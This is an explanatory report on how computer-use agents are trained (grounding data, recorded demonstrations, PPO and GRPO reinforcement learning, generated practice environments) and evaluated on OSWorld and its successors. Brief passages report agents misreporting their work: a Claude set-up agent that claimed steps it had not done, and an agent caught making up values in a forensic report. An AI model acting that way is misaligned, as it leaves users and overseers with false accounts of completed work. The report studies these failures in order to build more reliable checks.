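To learn grounding, a model needs screenshots with the position of each element marked. These are cheap to make in bulk, because a web page or an accessibility tree already lists where everything is. Qin and colleagues took the rectangle around each element, found its centre and divided by the size of the screen. Suppose a Submit button fills the rectangle from (1180, 40) to (1260, 80) on a 1280×720 screen:

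centre = ((1180 + 1260) ÷ 2, (40 + 80) ÷ 2) = (1220, 60)

target = (1220 ÷ 1280, 60 ÷ 720) ≈ (0.953, 0.083)

The model receives a screenshot and a description such as "Submit button in the top-right corner", and has to output the described element's position as fractions of the screen's width and height. This lets the model give positions in the same form at any resolution.

Recordings of people completing whole tasks are much scarcer. The table shows what ByteDance found in public datasets.

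| Platform | Labelled elements | Recorded sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 14.8 million | 6,400 |
| Mobile | 2.5 million | 145,000 |
| Desktop | 1.1 million | 0 |

ByteDance added its own data but did not publish how much. It also trained UI-TARS to compare two consecutive screenshots, describe what had changed and decide whether a click or key press had occurred. A model needs this skill to notice that a click has missed.

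A model that is good at grounding can still be a poor agent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from Alibaba, scored 46.5% on one grounding test, and a smaller OpenCUA model scored 45.7%. On OSWorld, however, the Qwen model completed 3.9% of the tasks, while the OpenCUA model completed 23.0%.

### Recording people at work

The OpenCUA team built a tool to help fill the gap in desktop data. It runs in the background on a person's own computer and records the screen, mouse and keyboard. The team released 22,625 recorded tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. The tasks cover more than 140 programs and 190 websites.

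A typical task produced thousands of small events, which a program merged into ordinary actions. For example, it turned a run of key presses into text and dropped most of the mouse's path. It also paired each action with a screenshot. For a click, it used a frame from before the mouse began to move, because at the moment of the click the cursor is already on the right button and would show the answer.

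Training on these pairs of screenshots and actions gave poor results. With about 27,000 recordings, the model completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks.

### Adding the reasons

A recording shows that someone opened a menu, but not why. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the missing reasoning for each step, based on the screenshots before and after it. They did not train their model on steps that Claude judged to be wrong, but the reasoning for the next step could mention the mistake and explain how to fix it. This made recordings with errors useful for training.

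In one comparison, this longer reasoning raised the OSWorld score from 11.5% to 15.3%. In another, training on a mix of short and long reasoning gave a score of 18.5%, compared with 13.1% for a single format.

ByteDance had also tried to add reasoning after the fact, and found it almost impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. For UI-TARS-2, it asked people to think aloud as they worked, then used speech recognition to transcribe them and a language model to tidy the text. Some were experts, and others were novices who had to explore an unfamiliar program or search the web for help, as the model often must.

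OpenCUA's results suggest that the reasoning can help even if the person never had those thoughts. ByteDance gave no scores for its unsuccessful trial, so it is unclear which method works better.

### Supervised training

Qin and colleagues trained two versions of UI-TARS, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on about 50 billion tokens. The data included roughly six million software tutorials from the web. The larger version scored 24.6% on OSWorld with 50 steps, slightly above the 22.0% Claude reached at its launch.

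OpenCUA used more data. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, which took eight days on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. The 72-billion-parameter model used about 266 billion tokens and 480 processors. These are the team's results on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 7 billion | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 32 billion | 34.8% |
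| OpenCUA-72B | 72 billion | 45.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Not published | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | 61.4% |

The largest OpenCUA model was also trained on more data, including 8,000 task attempts by a system built on OpenAI's o3, so the table overstates the effect of size. With model size fixed at 7 billion parameters, going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings raised the average score by 72%, and recordings from Windows and macOS also improved results on Ubuntu.

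To teach the first UI-TARS to handle its own mistakes, annotators reviewed its attempts, marked the errors and supplied the right actions. They also demonstrated how to recover after an error. Training then used *direct preference optimization*, which made the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

Annotators corrected UI-TARS-2 while it was working. The model proposed a thought and an action, and an annotator either accepted them or replaced them with better ones. The corrections therefore applied to screens that the current version of the model had reached.

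Even after supervised training, small differences between runs can determine whether a model completes a task. Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7-billion-parameter models on OSWorld 16 times, with randomness in its choices turned off and only minor differences in the starting state, such as the date. It completed about 20% of the tasks in a single run, but 39% at least once across the 16 runs. Some attempts failed only because the model did not click Save. RL can make such a model more consistent, because it already finds some solutions and has to learn to find them more often.

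### Practice with automatic checks

ByteDance ran UI-TARS-2 on several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Its practice tasks included finding information online, operating 690 websites and playing browser games. Every attempt needed a reward, and ByteDance produced it in different ways:

- In games, a script read the score or level from the running program.
- For questions with a known answer, a language model compared the agent's answer with the correct one.
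- For other web tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself acted as the judge, after extra training for this role. It received the text of the whole attempt and the last five screenshots.

The judge passed failed attempts fairly often. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, its F1 score, which reflects both false passes and missed successes, was 83.8 out of 100. ByteDance thinks training still worked because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, which deserve some reward. That is plausible, but ByteDance didn't report an experiment testing it.

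In its simplest form, RL searches for the model parameters θ that give the highest average reward:

J(θ) = E[*R*]

Here *R* is the reward for one attempt, often 1 or 0, and E means the average over the attempts the model would make. To raise this average, training gives each action an *advantage* *A*, which measures how much better things went than expected. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

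ByteDance used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how far one update can go. PPO tracks the ratio

*r* = new probability of the action ÷ old probability

and gives no further credit once *r* has moved too far from 1 in the favoured direction. If the upper limit is 1.2, a successful click that the model used to choose 10% of the time earns no extra credit for rising above 12% in that update. This stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. ByteDance set the upper limit fairly loosely so that rare but useful actions could catch on.

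### Crediting eight attempts

To calculate an advantage, training needs an estimate of how well the model should have done. PPO gets it from a second network that predicts the reward. A popular alternative, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares the results:

*A* = (*R* − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

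Each success: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Each failure: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so bad clicks in a successful attempt are rewarded too. These errors average out over many attempts. For example, if a useful click occurs in both successes and in three of the failures, its total credit is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ +1.73. A harmful click that occurs only in the other three failures gets a total of −1.73.

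The credit also depends on how hard the task is for the model.

| Successes out of 8 | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts fail, as happened to agents in World of Bits that never found a reward. It also learns nothing from a task it always completes. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

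Partial credit helps with the hardest tasks because, even when every attempt fails, training can still favor the one that came closest. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Microsoft Research and several universities, gives a failed attempt up to a tenth of a point, in proportion to the checks it passes. An attempt that passes three of four checks gets 0.075. If the other seven attempts pass none, the formula gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single success among seven complete failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

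Developers disagree about whether PPO or GRPO is better. In ByteDance's early experiments, PPO earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO. But at first, the predictions of PPO's second network often fell when the real rewards rose, so ByteDance had to train that network separately before starting RL.

### What practice added

UI-TARS-2 has 230 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. ByteDance reported the model's scores before and after the final round of reinforcement learning.

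| Test | Supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (web) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| 15 browser games (people = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

Apart from the games, most of the practice tasks at this stage were on the web, so the gains on desktops and phones suggest that some of the skill carried over from the web. The table understates what RL contributed overall, because the "supervised" model had already learned from earlier RL. In each round, ByteDance added the model's best attempts to the next supervised dataset.

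As training went on, UI-TARS-2 wrote less reasoning before each action in the web tasks, whereas models trained on mathematics often write more. ByteDance attributes this to agents making progress mainly by acting and looking at the result, so that once an agent can predict the right click, more reasoning helps little.

### The shortage of places to practise

Reinforcement learning needs software that the model can use, break and reset thousands of times. Someone has to install each program, fill it with realistic data, invent tasks and write the checks, which can take an expert weeks. OSWorld has 369 handmade tasks in nine programs.

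At Carnegie Mellon University, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, handed this work to AI agents. They used US economic data to pick 200 programs that matter to many occupations and can run for free on an isolated machine. LibreOffice Calc, for example, stands in for Excel. The process has four main steps:

1. A Claude agent writes scripts that install the program and load data, such as real medical scans for a radiology tool.
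2. A second Claude agent inspects screenshots, logs and files, and sends back a list of faults.
3. An agent tries out the program and designs about five tasks for it.
4. A cheaper model uses these as examples to write about 75 more, and an automatic filter removes any whose starting screen doesn't match the instructions.

This produced 12,103 tasks. The second agent was necessary because the first often stopped early or reported doing things it hadn't done. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a task in a psychology program that no agent could have completed, because the instructions were to press the arrow keys but the program accepted only the Shift keys.

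A model checks each attempt against a list of subtasks, using correct answers taken from the set-up scripts. On 60 attempts, its verdicts matched human ones 93.3% of the time. Verdicts from model-written checking scripts matched only 43.3% of the time, mostly because the scripts misread the files. A separate list of questions is used to detect cheating, and it revealed that an agent had made up values in a forensic report instead of copying them from the program.

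Aggarwal and colleagues then trained a model with 2 billion parameters on about 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, Kimi K2.5. The share of test tasks it completed rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, above the 3.9% of a model twice its size without this training. Its average score, which includes partial credit, rose by about 3.5 points each time the training data doubled.

The skills transferred poorly to other programs. When the model trained on a quarter of the programs, its average score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 on those programs, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the rest. Anthropic, by contrast, had said that Claude learned to use many programs after training on just a few. Size may explain the difference, since Claude is probably far larger and had learned much more in pretraining. If small models generalise this badly, they need practice in many more programs.

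### Simulated personal computers

Real work often involves several programs that share a history. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) created simulated computers for artificial users, to be used in long office tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues later built simulated computers with websites as well as files, and used them for reinforcement learning.

The project began with 36 fictional people, each with a job, contacts and ongoing plans. An AI agent filled in each person's computer one day at a time, adding messages, orders and documents that followed from the day before. By the last day, each computer held an average of about 50 local files and 172,000 database records. The websites are copies that run locally, so a model can't make a real purchase or send a real email by mistake.

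In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, compare an inventory with a product sheet, and put the right surge protector in a shopping cart. Two of the products have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the photos to find the one with a white body and a digital display. It then writes a note and messages a colleague.

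The researchers had a mix of AI agents try each task six times, three of them with a hint, and kept the task only if it met five conditions:

- The checking script and two AI judges agree on every attempt.
- The script fails the computer when nobody has done anything yet.
- At least one attempt succeeds.
- The three attempts without a hint don't all succeed.
- An AI judge sticks to the correct verdict after the researchers tell it the opposite.

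Only 341 tasks remained. The researchers used them to train two Qwen models, first on 100 demonstrations by a larger model and then through RL on 208 tasks. The larger Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, improved its average over eight outside tests from 42.8 to 53.4 and its score on OSWorld-Verified from 33.2% to 49.2%. RL without the demonstrations raised the average only to 48.1.

Reliable checks mattered most. In a separate experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned only from demonstrations. Its average score on four tests rose from 22.3 to 31.9 with all five conditions, but only to 22.6 when the judges no longer had to agree. ByteDance succeeded with an imperfect judge, but that judge only scored attempts, whereas a faulty check here could also let a badly designed task into the training data.

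The final checking scripts agreed with the majority of AI judges on 95 of 100 attempts, a much higher rate than the generated scripts in Gym-Anything achieved. The comparison favors the final scripts, though, because Gym-Anything compared its scripts' verdicts with those of people.

*SoftwareGym* (2026) generates the programs themselves, producing 182 desktop applications. After a model trained on attempts at tasks in these programs, the share of OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in three tries rose from 41.4% to 57.0%, even though it had not trained on any of OSWorld's applications. Training on generated programs can therefore improve performance on unfamiliar software, although Gym-Anything's very small model showed little such transfer.

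### Navigator n2 and the question of size

In August 2026, the company Yutori released a model with only 27 billion parameters that came close to some of the best models from the large labs. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the model's partial score (the average share of checkpoints passed) was 65.2%, compared with 66.1% for Fable 5. The Navigator figures are Yutori's own.

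By those figures, Navigator scored nearly twice as high on OSWorld-Verified as OpenCUA-72B, with fewer than half the parameters. Better training probably explains much of the gap, but Navigator can also use code and typed commands, while OpenCUA works only through the screen. To rename 100 photos, for example, Navigator can run one short command instead of clicking on each file.

Yutori trained its model with supervised training and RL, using more than 10,000 generated tasks across hundreds of programs. Its agents explored the software to find out what was possible, then tried the tasks to expose faulty checks. When the model could reliably do a task, Yutori moved that task to the supervised stage and replaced it in RL with a harder one. The company is also testing *self-distillation*, in which the model acts as its own teacher. In its experiments, this method reached peak performance four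 times as fast as RL on groups of attempts and worked well even on tasks where every attempt had failed.

Model size still matters when the training is the same. In the Microsoft project, the 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.2 to 21.7 on OSWorld 2.0, while the 4-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.9 to 1.0. A model that small may be unable to keep track of such long tasks, however it is trained.

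Small models also depend on larger ones during training. Claude generated the reasoning used to train OpenCUA, and Kimi K2.5 generated the examples used to train Gym-Anything's model. Yutori doesn't say which agents helped create the first tasks for Navigator, so Navigator's results don't show that a developer could reach this level without a larger model to learn from.

The main advantage of a small model is its price. Yutori says Navigator costs $1.46 per OSWorld 2.0 task, which makes it affordable to let the model take many steps. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Navigator scored 45.5% with a limit of 150 steps, compared with 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With 500 steps, Navigator scored 65.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 49.5%. The newest large models still scored higher at that limit, with 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

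## OSWorld, the test most labs reported

OSWorld tests whether an AI model can complete everyday tasks on a desktop computer. Xie and colleagues released it in April 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI, ByteDance and many others have used it to report their progress. The best model in the original paper completed 12.2% of the tasks. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had completed 83.4% of a revised version, while people had completed 72.4% of the original. Much of the rise in model scores comes from better models, but the tasks and their grading also changed, and nearly half the tasks need little or no clicking.

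### The tasks

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual machine with real programs and grades the result. Some earlier tests compared the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, so an agent that reached the same result in a different way failed. OSWorld's 369 main tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, because most Ubuntu software is free to use and inspect. The tasks cover eight applications, including Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice spreadsheet, and basic tools such as the file manager. Of these tasks, 101 require more than one program.

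Nine computer science students who co-wrote the paper spent about 1,800 hours making and checking the tasks. They took many from help forums, tutorials and videos, and kept some of the vagueness of real requests. In one task, a user has closed the slide panel in a presentation program and doesn't know how to get it back. In another, a user wants to get rid of "all the tracking things" from Amazon, meaning its cookies.

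People often ask for help when they are halfway through a job, so an OSWorld task can start midway. The harness restores the virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. It then downloads the files for the task, opens the right programs and, if necessary, turns to a certain page.

In 30 of the 369 tasks, the right answer is FAIL, for example because the program no longer has the feature the user wants. An agent that always answered FAIL would score 8.1%, which is more than any model in the original paper scored from screenshots alone.

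### A task and its checker

In one task, the user wants the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. The test runs as follows:

1. The harness downloads the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts, then opens the spreadsheet.
2. The agent reads the receipts and fills in the sheet. In the original experiments, it had at most 15 steps.
3. After the agent stops, the harness brings the spreadsheet to the front and copies the finished file off the virtual machine.
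4. A function called *compare_table* compares certain cells with a correct version that the researchers prepared. The rule for this task allows approximate matches.

This is *execution-based grading*, in which a program checks the final state of the machine or its files. As in WebArena, any route to that state counts, so the agent can type the numbers, paste them or write a script. For the Amazon task, the checker searches Chrome's stored cookies for any that belong to amazon.com. For a task about addressing an email, it reads the unsent message's recipients from the accessibility tree. The original test had 134 checking functions.

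A checker can recognise only the solutions its author thought of. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the spacing of the empty line, while selecting them separately does not. Both methods do what the user asked, but they produce different files, so a checker that compares the result with a single reference file marks one of them wrong.

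The same problem affected a task about joining two CSV tables, because the instruction didn't explain what to do with the second header row. The researchers had marked another task, changing the background in the code editor VS Code, as impossible. Some models found an extension that could do it, but the checker accepted only FAIL.

### The human baseline

Xie and colleagues measured human performance by testing computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used these programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. They completed 88% of a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, with a median time of 35 seconds.

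They completed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute and 81% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 50% of those that took longer. The last figure is partly circular, since a task could end up in the slowest group because people got stuck on it. Their success rate also varied by program, from 81% in the presentation software to 47% in the email program Thunderbird.

The baseline therefore shows how well a student does with unfamiliar software. An accountant who uses the same spreadsheet every day would probably do better on spreadsheet tasks. Unclear instructions or faulty checkers may also have caused some of the students' failures, as they can for models. Xie and colleagues did not report how many.

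### The first scores

The 12.2% in the original paper came from GPT-4, which worked from a text description of the screen. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.8%. Models often missed their targets when clicking, repeated actions that had failed, and lacked knowledge of particular programs.

Small changes to the screen also made the agents fail much more often. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded 51% of the time, then moved the windows, shrank them or opened irrelevant programs on top. The agent's success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. An agent that had learned to do the task in general should have been able to move or enlarge a window first.

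Scores on the original test then rose to 22.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 38.1% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent in January 2025.

### The 2025 revision

In July 2025, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how roughly ten people spent about two months working on more than 300 reported problems. Many of the reports came from companies that used the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. The group had spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

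The main repairs were these:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checker too strict | It rejected a cell over a "$" sign | Ignore formatting that leaves the content unchanged |
| Only one accepted answer | Joining two CSV files | Accept any of several correct results |
| Unclear instruction | Resizing an image or just one layer of it | Specify the scope, file format or amount |
| Website changed | The checker relied on the old page's code | Check the page's address, or use another site |
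| Dates no longer available | A booking period of four months | Extend the period to eight months or more |
| Faulty starting state | Set-up keystrokes arrived before a document had opened | Wait for the program to load |

Some checkers also began to give partial credit. A document comparison could now return any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

The new version kept the task names and replaced the old one in the same place, so people often call both versions OSWorld. Scores from before July 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones. OpenAI's 38.1%, for example, was on the original test. When XLANG Lab ran the API version of the Computer-Using Agent on the revised test, the agent scored 31.3% with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100. The model version, the harness and the tasks all differed, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the revision made the test harder.

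The human baseline has the same problem, because XLANG Lab compared the new scores with the students' 72% on the original tasks. People would probably score higher on the revised version, since clearer instructions and fairer checkers should help them as well as models. The lab gave no new human result.

### Bare models and larger systems

XLANG Lab separates models that work alone from *agentic frameworks*, which organise one or more models into a larger system. In a common design, one model plans the task and another finds where to click. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone, but 51.0% when Jedi-7B, a small grounding model, found where to click.

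XLANG Lab normally runs an agent itself before listing the result as verified, although trusted institutions can submit records of their own runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these results up to early August 2026. The table shows the best score of each kind by the end of each month, except for August, which covers only the first week.

| Date | Best bare model | Best larger system |
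|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 74.5% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
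| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence Indeed's agent, 90.2% |

Agent S3, from the company Simular, was the first verified system to pass the human baseline, in December 2025. It did so by making ten attempts at each task and choosing one. With a single attempt and Opus 4.5, it averaged 66.0%. Making ten attempts is fine on a virtual machine that resets, but not for a real task such as sending an email, because each attempt would send another one.

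Bare models passed the 72.4% baseline in spring 2026. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March from its own tests, and the first verified results above the baseline came in April, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and H Company's Holo3. Claude Opus 5 followed with 83.4% in August. Its lead over the students is too large to be due to chance, though the two scores come from different versions of the test. A higher success rate doesn't mean a model is faster. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites *OSWorld-Human*'s earlier finding that agents take longer than people.

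Small differences between models mean much less. Opus 5 has only one verified run. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin of error for 361 of them is about

1.96 × √(0.834 × 0.166 ÷ 361) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The test allows developers to leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive, so some results cover 361 tasks. The 2.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 is better at computer use.

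Scores also depend on how many steps a model is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same limit.

The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to a system built by the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed. The system can also run code. According to the Hangzhou news report by 赵 (2026), *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, the company credits the result more to its harness, which breaks up tasks, chooses tools and handles errors, than to the underlying model. The system completed all 24 operating-system tasks and 24 of 26 image-editing tasks, but scored only 78.8% on tasks that involve several programs. The company's founder called 90% the point at which agents become reliable enough for industry. That claim is generous, because the test consists mostly of short tasks and a failure rate of one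 in ten would be far too high for payroll.

### What the test measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the tasks in 2025, after the July revision. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample. They found the tasks realistic but mostly simple. The median task needs only six actions, and one task of that length is to fill the background of an open image with green. About 12% need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, which needs 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

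About 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. For example, a short script can fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets in a harness that gave it no separate tool for running code. The scores of models without a separate coding tool can therefore include some coding, and a higher score may come from better scripts as well as better use of the screen.

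This is a weakness only if the aim is to measure clicking. A user who wants the cells filled in probably doesn't mind how the agent does it. But a score earned this way is a poor guide to how well the agent would use software that has no files a script can edit.

In many tasks, the hardest part is guessing what the user means. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some slides, the "first text box" is part of a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. An assistant does need to interpret vague requests, but a model that makes a reasonable wrong guess loses the point even if it can use the program perfectly.

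Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people completed 72%. The share may be higher, because people can complete an ambiguous task by guessing what the instruction means.

**Faulty checkers.** About 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI tests. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The checker also requires the time to be noon on both days, though the instruction doesn't mention a time. In another task, which involves calculating a price from a table, the reference answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

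Other checkers are too lenient. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260%. The checker accepts any lower zoom level, even 10%, which would make the sheet unreadable.

If every faulty task rejected correct work, an agent could score little above 90%. But some accept incorrect work instead, and XLANG Lab has kept repairing tasks, so the actual maximum score is uncertain. Scores are now high enough that the remaining errors could account for a large share of the failures.

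About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, which can change. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and the checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor redesigns the page, no agent can pass. The revision replaced some of these checks, but not all.

The instructions also kept changing. XLANG Lab said its July 2025 update mainly changed the checkers and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that it had affected most instructions. Another 10% changed over the following months. Each correction makes the test fairer, but it can also raise scores even if the models have not improved.

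These faults can't explain a rise from 12% to over 80%, and Epoch AI agrees that much of the progress up to 2025 was real. But they make a gain of a few points hard to interpret. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor from the same group, has much longer tasks. Agents take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original.

### OSWorld-Pro and the kinds of error

An OSWorld checker usually gives zero both to an agent that fails at the start and to one that does everything except save the file. To find out where agents go wrong, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing the one before. The tasks are also more varied than OSWorld's. Each needs 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

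People reviewed each step of recorded attempts and noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether the subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. This took over 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. Wang and colleagues used the labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then graded new attempts. The judge agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal had been completed, close to the 95.6% agreement rate for a second person.

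An agent completes a task if it completes every subgoal that people marked as possible. The table gives results for six of the 14 models. The last column is the average number of steps a model took on an impossible subgoal.

| Model | Tasks completed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 39.8 |
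| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% | 20.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 80.7 |

The top four are too close to rank, since three percentage points is only nine tasks. The judge also has to grade all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly, so even a small error rate per subgoal can change whether a task counts as complete.

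Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Sol completed more of the subgoals. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have completed about 41% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Sol about 73%. Sol's failures therefore tended to leave the user less work to finish.

MiniMax M3, an open model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human baseline and eight points below Opus 5, but on OSWorld-Pro it was 47 points behind Opus 5. It did worst on the unfamiliar versions of Linux, where it completed 10.1% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that open models have had little training on such systems. A high score on OSWorld can therefore depend partly on familiarity with the standard Ubuntu desktop.

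The errors themselves differed from model to model:

- **Clicking.** Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, and it sometimes missed the button for closing a window. For Opus 5, the figure was 89%.
- **Dragging and moving the mouse.** This was a common weakness even among strong models. Sonnet 5 made progress with 45% of these actions and Opus 4.7 with 41%, though Opus 4.8 reached 74%.
- **Using the keyboard.** Claude models made progress with about nine in ten keyboard actions, compared with about three in four for the GPT-5.6 models.
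- **Wandering off.** Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with the goal.
- **Not giving up.** When a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu option didn't exist, Sonnet 5 kept trying for about four times as many steps as Opus 5.

The percentages for clicking, dragging and typing are less reliable than the task scores, because the judge was much worse at recognising progress than completion. People also disagreed more about progress. For example, they may disagree about whether a step counts as progress if it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

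## OSWorld 2.0 and tasks that take hours

The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, so a score above 80% doesn't show whether a model can finish a job that takes an hour or more. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (such as clicks and typed commands) per task, compared with about 30 in the original. When XLANG Lab announced the test on 26 June 2026, OpenAI and Meta were already using it to evaluate their latest models.

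The best model in the first results completed 20.6% of the tasks. The highest published figures have since doubled, but developers have used different tasks, graders and settings, so it is hard to tell which model is best.

### How the test works

The researchers wanted tasks whose steps depend on one another, rather than short tasks strung together. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. The annotators learned each program from tutorials and documentation, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Most tasks therefore come from people who studied a program for the project rather than those who use it for a living. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but its suggestions often had unrealistic files or combined unrelated operations.

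The tasks include filing an expense claim, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. Many use copies of familiar websites that the researchers host themselves, as in WebArena, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack. In some tasks, a new email or message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for information. The simulated user is a language model given only certain facts about the task.

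Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the checker applies them to the final state of the machine. This gives two scores:

- The *binary score* is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint.
- The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, with some checkpoints counting for more than others.

Programs do most of the checking, but a language model awards 11.5% of the points, for example by judging whether an edited image meets a list of requirements. In a trial on 20 tasks, the judgments of the model chosen for this role matched people's on 98.5% of these checkpoints.

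The human times are less reliable. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The main results also don't include a human score, so they don't show how often a person would pass all 27 checkpoints.

### A reimbursement claim

In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs back. The instruction says that the receipts should be in the user's email and that an earlier claim contains the necessary personal details. In a recorded attempt, the agent worked through the task as follows:

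1. It read the travel rules, which give a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for airfare.
2. It found the receipts in MailHub. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99.
3. It opened the earlier claim to get the employee number and cost centre, which aren't in any of the emails.
4. It filtered the bank account for travel and matched two flights and two Airbnb stays to their receipts.
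5. It wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents.
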